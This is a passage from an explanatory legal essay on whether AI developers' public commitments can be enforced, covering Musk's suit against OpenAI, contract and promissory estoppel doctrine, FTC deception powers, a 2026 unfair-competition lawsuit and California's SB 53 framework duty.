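Musk sued on 5 August 2024. He had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim. Each period could start after the wrong, on the day he discovered it or had reason to discover it. The table shows when each claim would have expired if a given event had started the period.

| Event | Trust claim expires | Unjust enrichment claim expires |
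|---|---|---|
| 2017: Musk begins to suspect that he is being "swindled" | 2020 | 2019 |
| March 2019: OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary that caps investors' returns | March 2022 | March 2021 |
| September 2020: Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | September 2023 | September 2022 |
| January 2023: Microsoft agrees to invest a further $10 billion | January 2026 | January 2025 |

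OpenAI relied on the events of 2017 and 2019. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until the 2023 deal, which he said removed the cap on profits. His claims would have survived only if the 2023 date had applied.

The dispute was possible because a promise to remain a nonprofit has no due date. In 2019, a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, which announced that its for-profit subsidiary would put the mission ahead of investors' returns. If Musk had sued that spring, OpenAI could have answered that it was still keeping its promise. But it then moved nearly all its staff and intellectual property into the subsidiary, and each new deal with Microsoft took it further from the original promise. Someone who waits to sue until such a change is beyond dispute may find that the limitation period started years earlier.

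Altman's and Brockman's reassuring replies gave Musk a reason to wait, and Gonzalez Rogers cited them when she refused to decide the issue without a trial. But the replies also showed that Musk had been worried enough to ask.

A safety pledge can erode in the same way. Suppose a developer makes a binding promise to publish thorough safety reports, then makes each report slightly shorter than the last. A complaint about the second report would look petty. If the tenth report contains nothing useful, the developer can argue that the customer should have noticed the decline years ago. OpenAI's computing pledge avoids part of this problem because its four-year limit sets a date by which the full amount is due.

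### Something given in return

A claimant who sues in time still needs a legally enforceable promise. A contract usually requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is whatever each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Musk could plausibly argue that his donations were consideration for a promise to stay a nonprofit, but neither the public nor the government paid anything for the White House commitments.

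Even if the government had paid, an ordinary citizen would probably have no claim. Under section 313 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a company that contracts with a government to serve the public is generally not liable to individual members of the public for the consequences of failing to perform, unless the contract or the law provides otherwise.

A customer is better placed to sue. A hospital that pays for access to a model, for example, could write the developer's testing policy into the contract and sue if the developer skipped the tests. If the developer only posted the policy on its website, the hospital would find it harder to enforce, because it would have to show that both sides had agreed to make the policy part of the contract.

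The English Court of Appeal's December 1892 decision in Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball shows that a statement to the whole public can still become a contract. The company sold a smoke ball, a device for inhaling carbolic fumes. During an influenza epidemic, it advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used the ball three times a day for two weeks and then caught the disease. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a ball, used it as directed for about eight weeks and caught influenza.

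The company called the advertisement a mere puff, a boast that no sensible person takes literally. The judges disagreed, chiefly because of the bank deposit. They held that a company can make an offer to the world at large, and that anyone who performs the conditions accepts it without having to notify the company first. The inconvenience to Carlill of using the ball counted as consideration, and the company also gained from the sales that such use encouraged.

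The advertisement was partly undated because it did not state how long the protection lasted after the two weeks of use. Lord Justice Lindley suggested that the protection lasted a reasonable time. The court did not need to fix that period, because Carlill fell ill while still using the ball.

American courts treat most advertisements as invitations to do business, but they enforce rewards and other offers with definite terms. A developer that promises $20,000 to anyone who finds a way around its model's safeguards has made an offer much like the smoke ball company's, and a researcher who does so on the stated terms can claim the money. "We will test every model before release" is different because the developer isn't asking the reader to do anything in return. A developer that wanted its testing pledge to bind could promise that, if it ever released an untested model, it would refund every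 subscriber who had joined in response to the pledge.

### Reliance without a bargain

Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding without consideration. Section 90 of the Restatement applies when the speaker should reasonably expect the promise to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, the promise has that effect, and only enforcing it can avoid injustice. California courts also require the promise to be clear and unambiguous.

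An employee may be best placed to bring such a claim. A researcher might, for example, have given up a secure university post in 2023 to join OpenAI's Superalignment team because of the promised computing power. OpenAI wanted researchers to join the team, so it could have foreseen that the pledge would attract them. The researcher would still have to prove that the pledge, rather than the salary or the company's reputation, had prompted the move. OpenAI would answer that the full amount is not due until July 2027, and that nobody could reasonably have counted on a large share in the first year.

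Even if the researcher won, the court might not order OpenAI to provide the computing power. Section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", so it might award only lost earnings. Someone who felt reassured by the same announcement but did not act on it would have no claim.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's false advertising claim because he had not relied on OpenAI's announcement. In December 2015, OpenAI announced that it would work to benefit humanity, free of any "need to generate financial return". But Musk, by his own account, had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, and he had helped write the announcement, so it could not have misled him.

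A promise can also be fraudulent if the speaker never meant to keep it. Brockman's notes were good enough evidence of this for Musk's fraud claim to survive until at least January 2026, though the jury did not decide that claim. Few critics of a safety pledge will have comparable evidence. A developer that sincerely made a pledge and later lost interest has not committed this kind of fraud.

### Who may complain

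Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing, partly because most of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, accounts that legally own a donor's gift before they pass it on. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI, they had done so, and he was suing over conditions he said he had attached.

She also traced how California had widened the right to enforce a charitable trust. Only the state's Attorney General could do so until Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians (1964), which extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust. In L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation (2005), the court let a donor sue. The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery and complained that the university had not appointed anyone qualified. Some older authorities excluded donors, but Gonzalez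 Rogers followed the modern trend of letting them sue.

None of this helps the general public. The court in Holt wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by outsiders. Past involvement is not always enough to sue either. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, could not sue over alleged self-dealing by its directors because the relevant statute gave that right to current members, and they had left. A charitable trust claim is also little use against a developer that raised its money from investors.

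Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, see the case as evidence that it is hard to rely on private individuals to hold nonprofits to their purposes. Public officials had more influence over the outcome. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year before completing its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit kept a 26% stake in the new company and some special rights over it.

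### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can take action against deceptive business practices under the FTC Act without being a party to a contract. A company can deceive people by publicly promising something and failing to do it.

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* (2023), a law firm's commentary, argues that this power covers the White House commitments. Senior people from each company affirmed them in public, and several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary programme for transferring Europeans' personal data. The agency judges a statement by the overall impression it gives an ordinary consumer, so a qualification that only a lawyer would notice does not always protect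 a company. Kelley Drye thought the promises to test models and report their limitations were definite enough to enforce at once, and noted that the states have nearly identical powers.

The argument is strongest against a company that claims to be keeping its commitments. "We test every model for these risks" is a statement about the present, which the FTC can show to be false. A pledge to prioritise research is much harder to use because, as Kelley Drye concedes, such words leave "wiggle room". The FTC must also show that the statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions. A report on a medical chatbot's errors could easily do so, but few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's research into systems that do not exist yet.

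A developer that openly withdraws a pledge is also less exposed to a deception claim than one that quietly ignores it, since deception depends on what people have been led to believe. Most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have had few chances to test how far the theory extends. Consumers cannot sue under the Act, so the FTC alone decides whether to bring a case. Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the agency would "probably" enforce the commitments, but enforcement depends on its leaders' priorities.

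### The November 2026 lawsuit

Private parties can sue under California's unfair competition law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under the state's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models and cited statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

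The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A claimant does not need a contract but must have lost money or property because of the practice. This excludes most people who are merely alarmed. Advocacy groups may be able to meet the requirement. The Supreme Court of California held in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to a threat to its mission as a loss, but not the cost of the lawsuit itself.

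Claimants under this law can get an order to stop the practice and the return of money they lost, but not ordinary damages. The nonprofits are asking for an exceptionally broad order, and a judge may think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole line of research.

Their case also differs from a claim over a pledge because they cite the companies' warnings as evidence that the work is dangerous. The nonprofits could win without proving that any company broke a promise to do something about the danger. A narrower suit might accuse one developer of selling a model as tested under its safety policy when it had skipped the tests. A customer who paid for the model because of that claim would have lost money, and the court could order the company to stop making the claim or run the tests.

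### California's duty to follow a published framework

SB 53, the California law that sets a date for some safety reports, also makes certain pledges enforceable. It requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most powerful models, and to comply with that framework.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test each such model for biological-weapons risks before release, then releases one without the test. Publishing the framework and failing to follow it would be enough for the same penalty that applies to a missing report. The Attorney General would not have to find anyone who had paid for the promise or relied on it. The law separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is complying, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

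The developer can still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is more lenient than *Asmus*, which required the employer to give reasonable notice before ending its policy. A company that rewrote its framework as Anthropic did in February 2026 could satisfy the 30-day rule by announcing the new version and its reasons on the day it took effect.

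The duty also requires only what the framework says. A developer that promises to pause must pause while the promise remains in its framework, but one that promises to "strongly consider" pausing need only consider it. The duty does not cover promises made elsewhere, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power, unless the developer includes them in its framework. A developer that writes a firm promise into its framework therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer promise avoids.
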